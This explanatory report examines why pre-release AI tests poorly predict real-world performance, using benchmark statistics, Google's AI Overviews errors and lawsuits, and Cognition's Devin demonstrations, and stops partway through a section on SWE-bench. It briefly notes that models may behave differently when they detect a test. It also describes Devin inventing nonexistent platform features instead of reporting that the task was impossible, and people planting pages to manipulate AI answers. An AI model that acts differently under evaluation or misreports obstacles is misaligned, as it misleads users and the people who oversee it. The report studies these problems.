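# AI products released on under-tested research: what laboratory tests missed, and how to test for real use

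## What a laboratory test can and cannot show about a product

Companies test AI products before releasing them, usually on a fixed collection of questions, images or recordings for which they already have the right answers. The products are then used by people who leave out important details, in hospitals with older scanners, and on streets with roadworks. Test results often carry over poorly to these conditions, with well-documented examples from search engines, coding tools, chatbots, hospital software and driverless cars. Researchers use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a system performs in tests before release and how it performs in use.

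Careless testing explains some of the gap between laboratory results and real use. Much of it would remain even if the testers made no mistakes, because a test only measures performance on the cases it includes, and users bring other cases.

### From model to product

Many recent AI products run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and generates text in reply to a prompt. Products that read X-rays or steer cars use other kinds of models, but companies bring them to market in much the same way.

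Developers first score a model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A high score is a research result. To turn the model into a product, the company adds a chat window, web search, filters for harmful content, and perhaps software that lets the model act on a computer. The benchmark score covers only the model, without the parts added for customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction by calling GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system that combines several models with these other parts.

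The next step is red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail before users do. They can adapt their attacks to the product, which a fixed benchmark does not allow, but what they find depends on who they are, what instructions they have and how many attempts they get. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean that the risk is low. The company may also run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version, the rest keep the old one, and the company compares the two groups. Deployment follows, when real users use the system in real conditions.

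An A/B test has the same logic as a randomized controlled trial, which assigns people or cases by chance to a group that uses a system or one that doesn't, then compares outcomes. In practice, the two tend to measure different outcomes. Companies usually run A/B tests on figures they already collect, such as how often people come back or press the thumbs-up button. A hospital trial might measure deaths or missed cancers, which takes far longer and costs far more.

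### What a score measures, and for whom

Construct validity is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of a hiring model that predicts how long people stay in a job. An employer sees a low forecast and concludes that the applicant lacks diligence. The forecast may be accurate, but it does not measure diligence, because people also leave over bad conditions or for a better offer.

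The same model can fail on external validity, the degree to which a test result holds for other people, places and conditions. Its makers could check it only against people the employer had hired, so nobody knows how well it works for the kind of applicant the employer used to reject.

Construct validity is a problem for LLM tests because LLMs hallucinate, meaning they present as fact output that their source or input does not support. A model taking a multiple-choice exam picks from a few options and cannot invent a court case, so a high score is weak evidence about how often it will make things up in open conversation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Multiple-choice questions appeared in 40% of them, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the articles offered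 any evidence of construct validity. Newer benchmarks may do better, but developers kept reporting scores on the old ones for years.

One example is AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, where LLMs have struggled. The exam questions are sound, but problems outside the exam tend to have less convenient numbers.

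### The arithmetic of a changed mix

The AIME case is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was tested on and those it receives in use. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying the problem, represents training and test data as mixtures of the same kinds of case in different proportions. The same mathematics applies to data from the laboratory and the market.

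Divide the inputs, then, into conditions *c*: clear and noisy recordings, say, or common and rare diseases. Let *w(c)* be the share of inputs that fall under condition *c*, and *a(c)* the system's accuracy on them. Overall accuracy is the weighted average

*A* = Σ *w(c)* × *a(c)*,

with the sum running over all conditions and the shares adding up to 1.

Suppose a system is right on 98% of clean inputs and 70% of messy ones. In the laboratory, 5% of inputs are messy, so it scores 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6%. In use, 40% are messy, so it scores 0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 70% = 86.8%. Although the model has not changed, the share of wrong answers nearly quadruples, from 3.4% to 13.2%.

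The loss of 9.8 points is the change in the messy share (35 points) multiplied by the difference in accuracy between clean and messy inputs (28 points). If either is zero, there is no loss, which is why some shifts do no harm. Koh and colleagues picked their ten datasets because performance dropped on them, but it barely changed on several others they examined, which also had real differences between places or users. Accuracy can differ a lot between conditions. On one of the ten datasets, where a model classifies land use from satellite images, accuracy was 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa, so a score for the whole world depends heavily on how many images come from each region.

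A changed mix can also reverse a ranking. Add a second imaginary system, right on 94% of clean inputs and 90% of messy ones:

| Setting | Messy inputs | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 5% | 96.6% | 93.8% |
| Use | 40% | 86.8% | 92.4% |

A buyer who relies on the laboratory figures picks the worse product. The two systems perform equally well when one input in six is messy. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026), a study of methods for looking up skills for AI agents, reports a real case in which changing the weights of two kinds of query changed which method ranked first, although every method's predictions stayed the same.

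The mix of requests in real use can differ greatly from the mix in a benchmark. *RealSWE* (2026) compared 718 requests that users had typed to coding agents with 1,229 problem statements from two standard coding benchmarks. It found that 88% of the users' requests were bare and underspecified, along the lines of "Server crashes on empty input, fix it," versus 7% of the benchmark problems. These counts show how common such requests are, but not how accurately models handle them. Some evidence on accuracy comes from another field, factual question answering. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), every model did significantly worse on underspecified questions than on fully specified ones, in every dataset. Coding is probably similar, in which case inputs that models handle badly are far more common in real use than in the benchmarks.

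In principle, testers could correct for this. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) describes a general method for reweighting results from one population to estimate performance in another. But testers need to know how common each kind of input is in real use, and where the data are sensitive, as in medicine or finance, getting enough real data can be nearly impossible, according to *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026). The laboratory test also needs enough messy inputs to measure accuracy on them. If 5% of 1,000 test inputs are messy, there are only 50. If the system gets 35 of those right, its true accuracy on messy inputs could plausibly be between 57% and 83%, and the forecast for accuracy in use between about 82% and 92%. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks came with uncertainty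 estimates or statistical tests. Reweighting also can't account for a condition that never occurs in the test, because there are no results to reweight.

### What users add

Even with perfect weights, the formula does not account for how users change what the system is told or what they do with its answer.

Counting vague prompts as one more condition only partly accounts for the first. People write their second message in reaction to the system's first reply, so many of the inputs do not exist until somebody uses the product, and a different model would have led to different ones. The formula does not cover the second at all, because *a(c)* counts right answers, and a user may ignore a right answer or catch a wrong one.

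*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured the two effects together. The researchers first put 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement to two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, with no user involved. For the main study, they recruited 650 online workers, who answered some questions alone and others with one of the models as a chatbot, and earned ten cents for each right answer. When the models could reply only with a letter, as in the usual benchmark format, their accuracy differed from that of people working with them by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the models answer freely cut the difference by about half, to 10 points.

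The rest came from the users. They lowered accuracy by leaving out parts of the question, and sometimes raised it by noticing faulty reasoning. On the mathematics questions, people using GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Llama-3.1-8b made more mistakes for users to catch, and its mathematics scores did not fall further when people used it. GPT-4o alone scored 25 points higher than Llama-3.1-8b. The gap was 9 points when users went straight to the chatbot and 5 points when they first tried the question themselves.

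These workers started with a complete exam question, whereas someone with a rash or a broken spreadsheet has to work out what to ask. The study may well understate how much users can change the results.

### The evaluation gap and its causes

Performance in tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk", according to Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on more than 100 experts. They call this evaluation gap a central challenge in judging what AI systems can do, and attribute it to the fact that many common tests are out of date, suffer from data contamination or cover a narrow set of tasks.

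Contamination happens when a model has trained on questions later used to test it, so it can recite answers it could not have worked out. In the formula, this inflates *a(c)* in the laboratory but not in use. Most developers neither track contamination nor disclose it. A narrow test gives zero weight to most of what people do with a product. Tests can also become outdated through saturation, when most models score near the top and their scores hardly distinguish them.

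Benchmarks can miss some faults entirely. In one experiment, researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A newer problem is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each.

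The evidence in this report dates from before December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. But better models do not necessarily narrow the gap between laboratory and real-use performance. Improvement on messy inputs is what narrows it. If the first system in the worked example rose from 98% to 100% on clean inputs and stayed at 70% on messy ones, it would score higher in both settings, but the gap would widen from 9.8 points to 10.5.

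### Where the research goes, and why products go out early

Measuring the gap requires research on systems in use, and there is little of it. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, written between January 2020 and March 2025 at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Of these, they identified 1,178 on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on two areas of pre-deployment work, alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and testing and evaluation. Even within testing and evaluation, only about 15 to 35% of the papers dealt substantively with systems after release.

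Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on high-stakes subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and hallucinations. These made up 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers, or 67 papers when each is weighted by the company's share of its authors. Nine were about medicine. The universities' share was also low, at 6%, and one likely reason is that the companies hold the records of what users ask and what the systems reply.

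The survey is limited because it used language models and keyword searches to sort papers, largely from their titles and abstracts. A company that monitors its product closely but publishes nothing would also appear to do no research, though outsiders have to rely mostly on published work.

Commercial pressure works against longer testing. A firm that holds a product back for more tests risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, as Bengio and colleagues note. It also bears only part of the loss if the product fails, because many of the harms fall on other people and liability law is unsettled. A more respectable argument for early release is that some failures appear only in wide use. Strauss and colleagues add that firms have a reason to keep quiet after release, because detailed logs can reveal bias, leaks of private data or manipulation, which no firm wants to publicize. The maker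 of the first system in the worked example already has a score of 96.6% before launch. To discover the lower figure of 86.8%, it would have to pay to collect messy inputs and delay the product.

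## Google's AI answers in search

In February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot meant to compete with ChatGPT, and advertised it on Twitter with a short animation. In it, a parent asks Bard which new discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about. One of Bard's answers wrongly said that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. *Google AI chatbot Bard offers inaccurate information in company ad*, a Reuters report published by IBTimes UK, pointed out that the Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such pictures in 2004. The advertisement had more than 880,000 views when the report came out.

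Payload, a space news outlet, traced Bard's error to phrasing. In 2022 Webb took its first images of a planet outside the solar system, HIP 65426 b. A page announcing Webb's first image of such a planet is easy to misread as announcing the first image by any telescope, so Bard may have based its answer on a misreading of an accurate page.

Google's shares fell nearly 8% by midday on the day the error became widely known, and Fortune (2023) attributed the drop to the mistake. A fall in share price is a poor measure of how serious an error is, but this one was easy to avoid because Google had picked the question itself and had only a few sentences to check. Google does not pick the billions of queries its search engine answers each day, and in 2024 it began putting AI answers at the top of its results.

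### How AI Overviews work

Google calls these answers AI Overviews and opened them to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Software first decides whether a query should get an Overview. If it should, the search engine retrieves relevant pages and a customized version of Google's Gemini model writes a summary. The summary appears above the ordinary results, with links to pages that should support it. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation.

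In a blog post two weeks after the launch, Google argued that this design mostly prevents hallucination because it limits Overviews to what "top web results" support. It wrote that errors usually come from misreading the query, misreading the language on a page, or a lack of good pages. But not all the websites that Overviews cite are top results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery collected 7,583 Overviews in March and April 2026. On average, 29.8% of the websites an Overview cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query. Those websites were no less credible than the others.

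Retrieval fails most visibly on topics with few good pages, where a bad page can easily rank first. Search specialists call such a topic a data void. The best-known example is the query "How many rocks should I eat?" Almost nobody had written seriously about the question, but a maker of geological software had republished a satirical article about it on its website. The Overview presented the satire as fact and linked to that website. Another Overview repeated advice from a forum to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

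In the rocks case, the linked source was written as a joke, and the model summarized it faithfully. A test that only checked Overviews against their sources would have passed the answer.

People can also fill a data void on purpose. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place, with himself at the top of a list of tech journalists. A day later, Google named Germain first among tech journalists known for competitive eating. The same method may also have been used for fraud. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to the FBI, an Oregon man used manipulated Overviews to pass as a professional football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. Most private individuals have few reliable pages about them, so a false biography is easy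 to plant.

The model can also misread an accurate page. When someone asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the Overview stated that there was no record of his induction, but linked to the organization's website, which lists him among its 165 inductees.

The links in an AI Overview can be unhelpful whether or not its answer is correct. When asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, an Overview answered 1987, but the museum opened on May 11, 1986. One of its three links led to a Facebook post that gave no opening date, one to a travel blog that was vague about it, and one to a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987, so a reader who followed all three still would not have known which year was right.

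The links in Google's AI answers may not show where an answer came from. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that the model sometimes writes its answer first and looks for matching pages afterwards. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happens, because they see only the finished text.

### What Google tested before launch

Google says that it tested Overviews extensively before release, using red-teaming, evaluations of sample typical user queries, and a trial on a share of live search traffic. These tests were reasonable, and nothing in Google's post suggests that it skipped a standard one, but they were unlikely to catch the question about rocks.

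Suppose that a certain kind of query makes up one in a million searches. If testers draw 10,000 queries at random, the chance that their sample contains even one of that kind is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

If one query in a million is of a certain kind, testers would need to sample about 3 million queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and somebody would have to judge the answers. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or nearly 14 billion a day, so people would enter that kind of query about 14,000 times a day. Even if the system got every one of them wrong, its overall accuracy in the weighted average from the previous section would fall by only 0.0001 percentage points.

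Rare queries matter because there are a great many kinds of them, and a sample of typical queries reveals almost nothing about any one kind.

The test on live traffic must have included far more unusual queries than a hand-checked sample could, but errors are harder to notice there. A user who receives a plausible but wrong date has no reason to complain and may leave satisfied. Google did not explain how it judged the answers or how many people checked them.

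Releasing the feature also changed what people searched for. According to Google, practically no one had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. Afterwards, people entered nonsensical queries to see what would happen. Testers could not have found these queries in records of past searches. A red team could have invented some of them, and perhaps did, but a handful of testers cannot think of everything that several million users will try for fun.

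Google's defense has some merit. Many of the screenshots were fake, including ones about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant, and the real errors mostly came from odd searches. Probably nobody followed the advice to eat rocks. However, readers could easily spot absurd errors, such as a joke presented as geology, while an Overview that misstates a page about a medicine looks just like a correct answer.

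Google made more than a dozen changes in response. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited satire and user-generated content, and showed Overviews less often where they had not helped. There is some evidence that Overviews rely less on user-generated content than the rest of the page does, possibly because of the new limits. In data from Xu and colleagues, 14.2% of the links in Overviews led to social media, forums and video platforms, compared with 49.9% of the ordinary first-page results.

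### One violation in 7 million

Google also reported in its post that it had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an Overview.

This figure counts policy violations, not errors. The policies cover material that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against Google's rules, and most false statements are none of these. For example, an Overview that gives the wrong opening year for a museum violates no policy. If 9% of the answers to 7 million queries were wrong, there would be 630,000 wrong answers, but there could still be no policy violations.

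Counting unique queries also gives a question that one person asked the same weight as one that a million people asked, so the figure does not show how many users saw a violation. It includes only the violations that Google found. According to the post, Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts that Google had long shown above its results, but it gave no accuracy figure for either.

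### The Oumi test

The AI startup Oumi estimated the accuracy of Overviews at the request of the New York Times. It ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and repeated them in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, The Star's reprint of the Times article, gives the figures in the first two rows below. The third row follows from them.

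| Result | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were correct | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that their links did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| All answers that were both correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |

With this many searches, chance cannot explain an improvement of six points. Wrong answers had fallen by two fifths by February, so users who read the answer and moved on were better off, but those who wanted to check it were worse off. Users who wanted to check were probably a minority, since Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

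Google replied that Oumi's study had "serious holes". Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. Google objected that some of the benchmark's answers are wrong and that its questions do not resemble real searches.

The first objection probably means that Overviews are a little more accurate than Oumi's figures suggest, because errors in the answer key mostly cause correct answers to be marked wrong. It does much less to explain the improvement, since Oumi used the same benchmark both times. The second objection is fair, but it is hard to say whether Overviews would make more or fewer errors on real searches. OpenAI mostly kept questions that at least one of its own models had answered incorrectly, so everyday factual searches are probably easier. But real users also write vague queries and ask for advice, neither of which SimpleQA covers. Google's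 own published test of Gemini 3 without search found incorrect information in 28% of answers. The company says that Overviews do better because they can draw on search results, which is consistent with Oumi's figures.

Oumi used AI to grade the answers, and an AI grader makes mistakes too. Agnoli and colleagues later checked HallOumi, Oumi's model for deciding whether a source supports a statement, against human coders. On 100 statements from health Overviews, the two agreed 81 times. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the humans found support where HallOumi found none. Oumi's figure of 56% is therefore probably too high. The rise from 37% is harder to dismiss, because a grader that is equally strict both times should still detect a change. But the rise could be misleading if Gemini 3 paraphrases more freely than Gemini 2 did and the grader treats paraphrases as unsupported.

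### Tens of millions of errors an hour?

The most widely repeated claim from the New York Times article was that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million.

Google doesn't show an AI Overview for every search. When Xu and colleagues entered 55,393 trending queries, 13.7% produced one. At that rate, Google would show 78 million Overviews an hour, and about 7 million would be wrong if the benchmark's 9% error rate held. If the error rate on ordinary searches were 3%, about 2.3 million would be wrong.

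The 13.7% figure is not reliable for all searches either, because half of the trending queries were about sports and many were just a name or a fixture. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of other queries. They would have to appear on about two in five searches to produce 20 million errors an hour at the benchmark's error rate. That is possible, but nobody outside Google has the data to show it. "Millions an hour" is a safer claim and still describes a serious problem.

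The calculation may also miss errors, because a benchmark question has one right answer, while the average Overview in the study by Xu and colleagues made about 13 separate claims. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes an Overview that gave the correct age at which Dick Drago died but the wrong date of death. If the benchmark question is only about his age, that Overview counts as correct.

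Xu and colleagues used an AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the cited pages. For 7.0% of claims, no cited page mentioned the point. Cited pages contradicted another 2.7% and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. In total, 11.0% of claims were unsupported (the parts add to 11.1% because of rounding). The model matched the agreed human label on 98 of 100 claims.

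The 11.0% is best read as an upper limit on the share of unsupported claims. The researchers did not collect social media pages, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also often changed by the time the researchers saved them, so a correct forecast could look false. The rate does not directly measure whether claims are true, because a cited page can support nonsense, as in the rocks example.

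### News and health

Google says it aims not to show AI Overviews for hard news, where up-to-date information matters, and that it has extra protections for health. AI Overviews have contained errors on both subjects.

In late 2025, Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a story about a possible lawsuit over the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan and asked Google when Hogan had died. The answer in the AI Overview was that there were no credible reports of the death. A newspaper article headlined "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death" appeared directly beneath it.

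The largest study of AI answers about news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), tested chat assistants rather than AI Overviews. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with serious faults in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Google's Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

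The broadcasters have an interest in how AI companies use their reporting, but they also know the stories, and they judged the answers themselves instead of using a model. The BBC had run a similar test several months earlier, and on its own questions the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. Companies have since replaced those models, so the 2025 error rates are weak evidence of current ones.

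In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation into Google's AI Overviews on health. In one example, an Overview on the normal range for liver blood tests listed numbers with little context and didn't account for a patient's sex, age or ethnicity. Specialists warned that people with serious liver disease might think their results were normal and miss a follow-up appointment. Google replied that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many cases the information was not inaccurate and came from reputable websites. The specialists and Google may both be right, because a list of correct reference values can still mislead a patient who doesn't know which of them apply.

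Google then removed the Overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and for the same question about liver function tests. The Guardian found that slightly different wordings, such as "lft reference range", still produced an Overview. Google had written in 2024 that it does not simply fix queries one by one, but here, at least at first, it seems to have done something close to that.

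By September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues had run a much larger test. They asked Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations with marking schemes written by physicians, and got an Overview for 96.4% of them. GPT-4.1, which agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, graded the Overviews against those schemes. Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. About 89% of the lost accuracy points were for omissions rather than false statements, partly because the physicians had written the schemes for longer chatbot answers.

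Two other measures from this study give opposite impressions of the Overviews. On a general check for factual errors, 93.4% passed. But for 2,065 questions, the physicians had also named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions made at least one such claim. A company could truthfully advertise the first figure, but the second is more useful to a patient because the physicians had thought about what could go wrong with each question. The Overviews did better when a question described a possible emergency, with 94.9% referring the user to care with suitable urgency.

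After correcting for HallOumi's strictness, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had a usable citation, give or take about 12 points. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. Well-supported Overviews were no more accurate than poorly supported ones, and Overviews without links scored about as well as the rest. So a high rate of supported statements would not guarantee good medical information, and the number of links under an answer does not indicate its quality.

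Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8% of claims in health Overviews, a much higher share than in the HealthBench data. Their health sample had only 74 Overviews, all from trending searches, while half of the HealthBench questions ran to 31 words or more. Difficulty can explain only part of the gap, because support within the HealthBench data fell only from 52.2% on the simplest questions to 46.3% on the most complex, before the correction. The counting method probably matters more. Xu and colleagues broke the text into single facts and accepted a source that backed a fact in broad terms, whereas HallOumi passed or failed whole statements. Figures for "supported" answers are hard to compare without knowing which method the testers used.

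### False statements about people and companies

Some rare queries matter a great deal to one person or company. In January 2026, two related publishing companies in Munich found that searching for a company name together with the German word for "scam" produced an Overview that described the company as known for dubious business practices. It listed subscription traps and unexpected bills for services such as directory entries, based on phone calls that never took place. The model had mixed up the publishers with other companies, a connection that none of the linked pages made.

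The publishers sent Google a formal demand on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that address and pointed them to an online form. They used the form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. On May 28, LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The ruling became widely known in June.

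German law had treated search engines leniently because they only help people find what others have written. A search engine had to act once someone had alerted it to a clear violation. Google argued that the same rule should apply to Overviews, and that users know to check AI answers against the links. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) explains that the court rejected both arguments. It held that an Overview contains new statements, and that only Google can compare them with the underlying pages before users see them. Whoever makes a false statement is not excused because a reader might disprove it through further research. The court added that if everyone regarded Overviews as unreliable, as Google's argument implied, they would not be of much use.

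Google announced that it would appeal. In The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, a spokesperson described the case as one of "specific and narrow errors". Google had defended itself similarly in 2024, when it attributed the odd results to searches that people rarely make. A search for a publisher's name and "scam" is rare, so a test using a sample of typical queries would probably miss it. But according to the judgment, Google did not dispute that its own autocomplete suggested the query to people who typed in the publisher's name.

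No appeal court appears to have ruled by early December 2026, and lower courts have taken different views of what an AI summary is. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results on June 1. The court reasoned that users understand the text as a summary of other people's websites. The Berlin decision does not directly contradict the one in Munich, because the two cases involved different areas of law.

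On September 24, a court in Aachen followed the Munich court in a case about AI Mode, a part of Google Search that writes longer answers. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how a search for a doctor's name and the German word for being suspended from work brought up a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned a different former professor. The doctor explained the mix-up to Google the same day, but Google replied that it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter did not change its decision. The court held Google responsible and noted that the company could easily have learned that the statements were false by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI.

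## Coding agents: a demonstration that did not replicate, and better tests since

A coding agent uses an LLM to write and run code for a user. The LLM reads and edits files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step, sometimes for hours without help. In March 2024 the startup Cognition introduced an agent called Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. Few people outside the company could try Devin at first, so most had to judge it by Cognition's videos and one benchmark score.

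### Why a demonstration is weak evidence

A demonstration shows that a system did something once. The company chooses the task and rarely discloses how many attempts it made, what it cut from the video, or what it would have counted as a failure.

The number of attempts matters a great deal. Suppose that an agent succeeds on 15% of its attempts. The chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 80%.

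A company that films ten attempts and publishes the best one will therefore probably have a success to show, and viewers cannot tell it from the work of an agent that nearly always succeeds. Knowing that the company made only one attempt would help only a little, since an agent that fails 19 times in 20 still has a 5% chance of passing. If the company does not state a scoring rule in advance, it can also decide afterwards what counts as success.

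Editing can also make a demonstration misleading. In December 2023 Google released a six-minute film in which its Gemini model appeared to watch a person's hands and chat about what it saw. When the person made the gestures for rock, paper, scissors, Gemini named the game. Google told Bloomberg's Parmy Olson that it had given the model still images and typed prompts. Its blog post about the film showed that the prompt for that scene included a hint that the person was playing a game. The video's description mentioned shortened answers and reduced delays, but a viewer would still have assumed the conversation was live. Google said in its defense that the prompts and outputs were real. That may well be true, but the film showed a way of using Gemini that Google had not tested.

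### Devin's freelance job

One of Cognition's videos, "Devin's Upwork Side Hustle", showed Devin doing a paid job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The customer wanted to run image-recognition models for detecting road damage, which were in a public code repository. In the video, Devin installs the software, fixes errors and produces results. Mowshowitz's *On Devin* (2024) collected early reactions, including one from Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity. Srinivas called it the first demo of any agent that seemed to reach human level and "works reliably", though reliability is hard to judge from one success.

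In April 2024 Carl Brown, a software developer with decades of experience who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the job posting and the repository. The customer had asked for instructions on running the models on an Amazon cloud server. Cognition had left that request out of its prompt, and Devin did not write any instructions.

Brown also found that some of the errors Devin fixed were in files that do not exist in the repository, so Devin had probably created those files and was repairing its own mistakes. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* lists this among Brown's main criticisms. The repository's documentation already explained how to run the models, so the job needed little new code. Brown did it in about 36 minutes, whereas timestamps in the video suggest that Devin took more than six hours.

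Brown called the Upwork claim a lie in his title, as 80 Level reported in *First AI software engineer creators are accused of lying*. His evidence strongly supports his central point, that Devin did not do what the customer had asked, but it does not show that Cognition faked the footage. Devin did get someone else's software running and produce output from it, which was unusual for an agent in early 2024. But the demonstration failed by the scoring rule in the job posting.

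### A month of ordinary tasks

Brown examined one task that Cognition had chosen. Hamel Husain, Isaac Flath and Johno Whitaker, of the AI research company Answer.AI, gave Devin 20 tasks from their own work. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) reports that 14 failed, 3 succeeded and 3 were inconclusive.

Devin completed its first task, copying data from the note-taking service Notion into Google Sheets. It read the documentation for both and guided the user through the account settings. It also built a tool for tracking the historical positions of planets, following instructions that Whitaker sent from a phone. It failed at later tasks that looked no harder. One team member spent several hours trying to get Devin to add a check for conflicting database values, then gave up and wrote the feature in about 90 minutes. Another asked for a visual theme and got one that looked right but had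 no effect, because the colors on the screen came from the default theme.

The team could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed. This may have been a bigger problem for them than the failure rate, since a user who knows which tasks an agent can do can give it only those. Their table does contain a hint of a pattern, as Devin succeeded at none of the nine tasks that involved existing code and three of the eleven others. But if success were unrelated to the type of task, all three successes would still fall among those eleven about one time in seven.

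TweakTown got its 85% failure rate by counting the inconclusive tasks as failures. In one of these, a team member asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on the cloud platform Railway, which Railway does not support. Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features that did not exist. An experienced engineer would probably have reported the problem within an hour, so the task can reasonably be counted as a failure.

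The test was small. With 3 successes in 20 tasks, Devin's true success rate on similar work could plausibly have been from 5% to 36%. The people who wrote the prompts also judged the results, and they counted one research task as a success even though its code was not fully correct, because the user only wanted the general idea. Answer.AI also relies on uncommon tools of its own, which Devin handled badly.

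That range includes the benchmark score Cognition published in March 2024. Devin fixed 79 of 570 problems (13.86%) in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, which was roughly three times the previous best. The close match with Answer.AI's 15% is partly luck, because the tasks were different. Still, a buyer who relied on the score instead of the videos would have expected most tasks to fail.

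### What Cognition has reported since

Cognition's later statements about Devin are more modest than the video and include figures. In a review published in November 2025, Cognition reported that customers had merged, or accepted, 67% of Devin's pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), up from 34% a year earlier. It said Devin was best at clearly specified tasks with checkable results that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours.

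The merge rate comes from real customers, so it is much better evidence than a video. But it leaves out tasks on which Devin never proposed a change, and it would also rise if customers learned which jobs to give Devin. Much of the improvement is probably real, because the underlying models got much better over that year, but the merge rate alone doesn't show how much of the rise came from each cause.

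Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a customer story from the maker of Claude, says that in early 2024, when Cognition released the Upwork video, the basic mechanics of an agent "barely held together". In it, Silas Alberti, Cognition's senior vice president of research, says Claude Fable 5 is the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight in Devin. A customer story is advertising, but Cognition has also been frank about remaining faults. Its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which announced a new benchmark, concedes that models still struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints, so people have to step in.

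### How SWE-bench scores a code change

Researchers released SWE-bench in 2023, and it became the standard way to compare coding agents. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem begins with an issue (a report of a bug or missing feature) that the project's developers later resolved.

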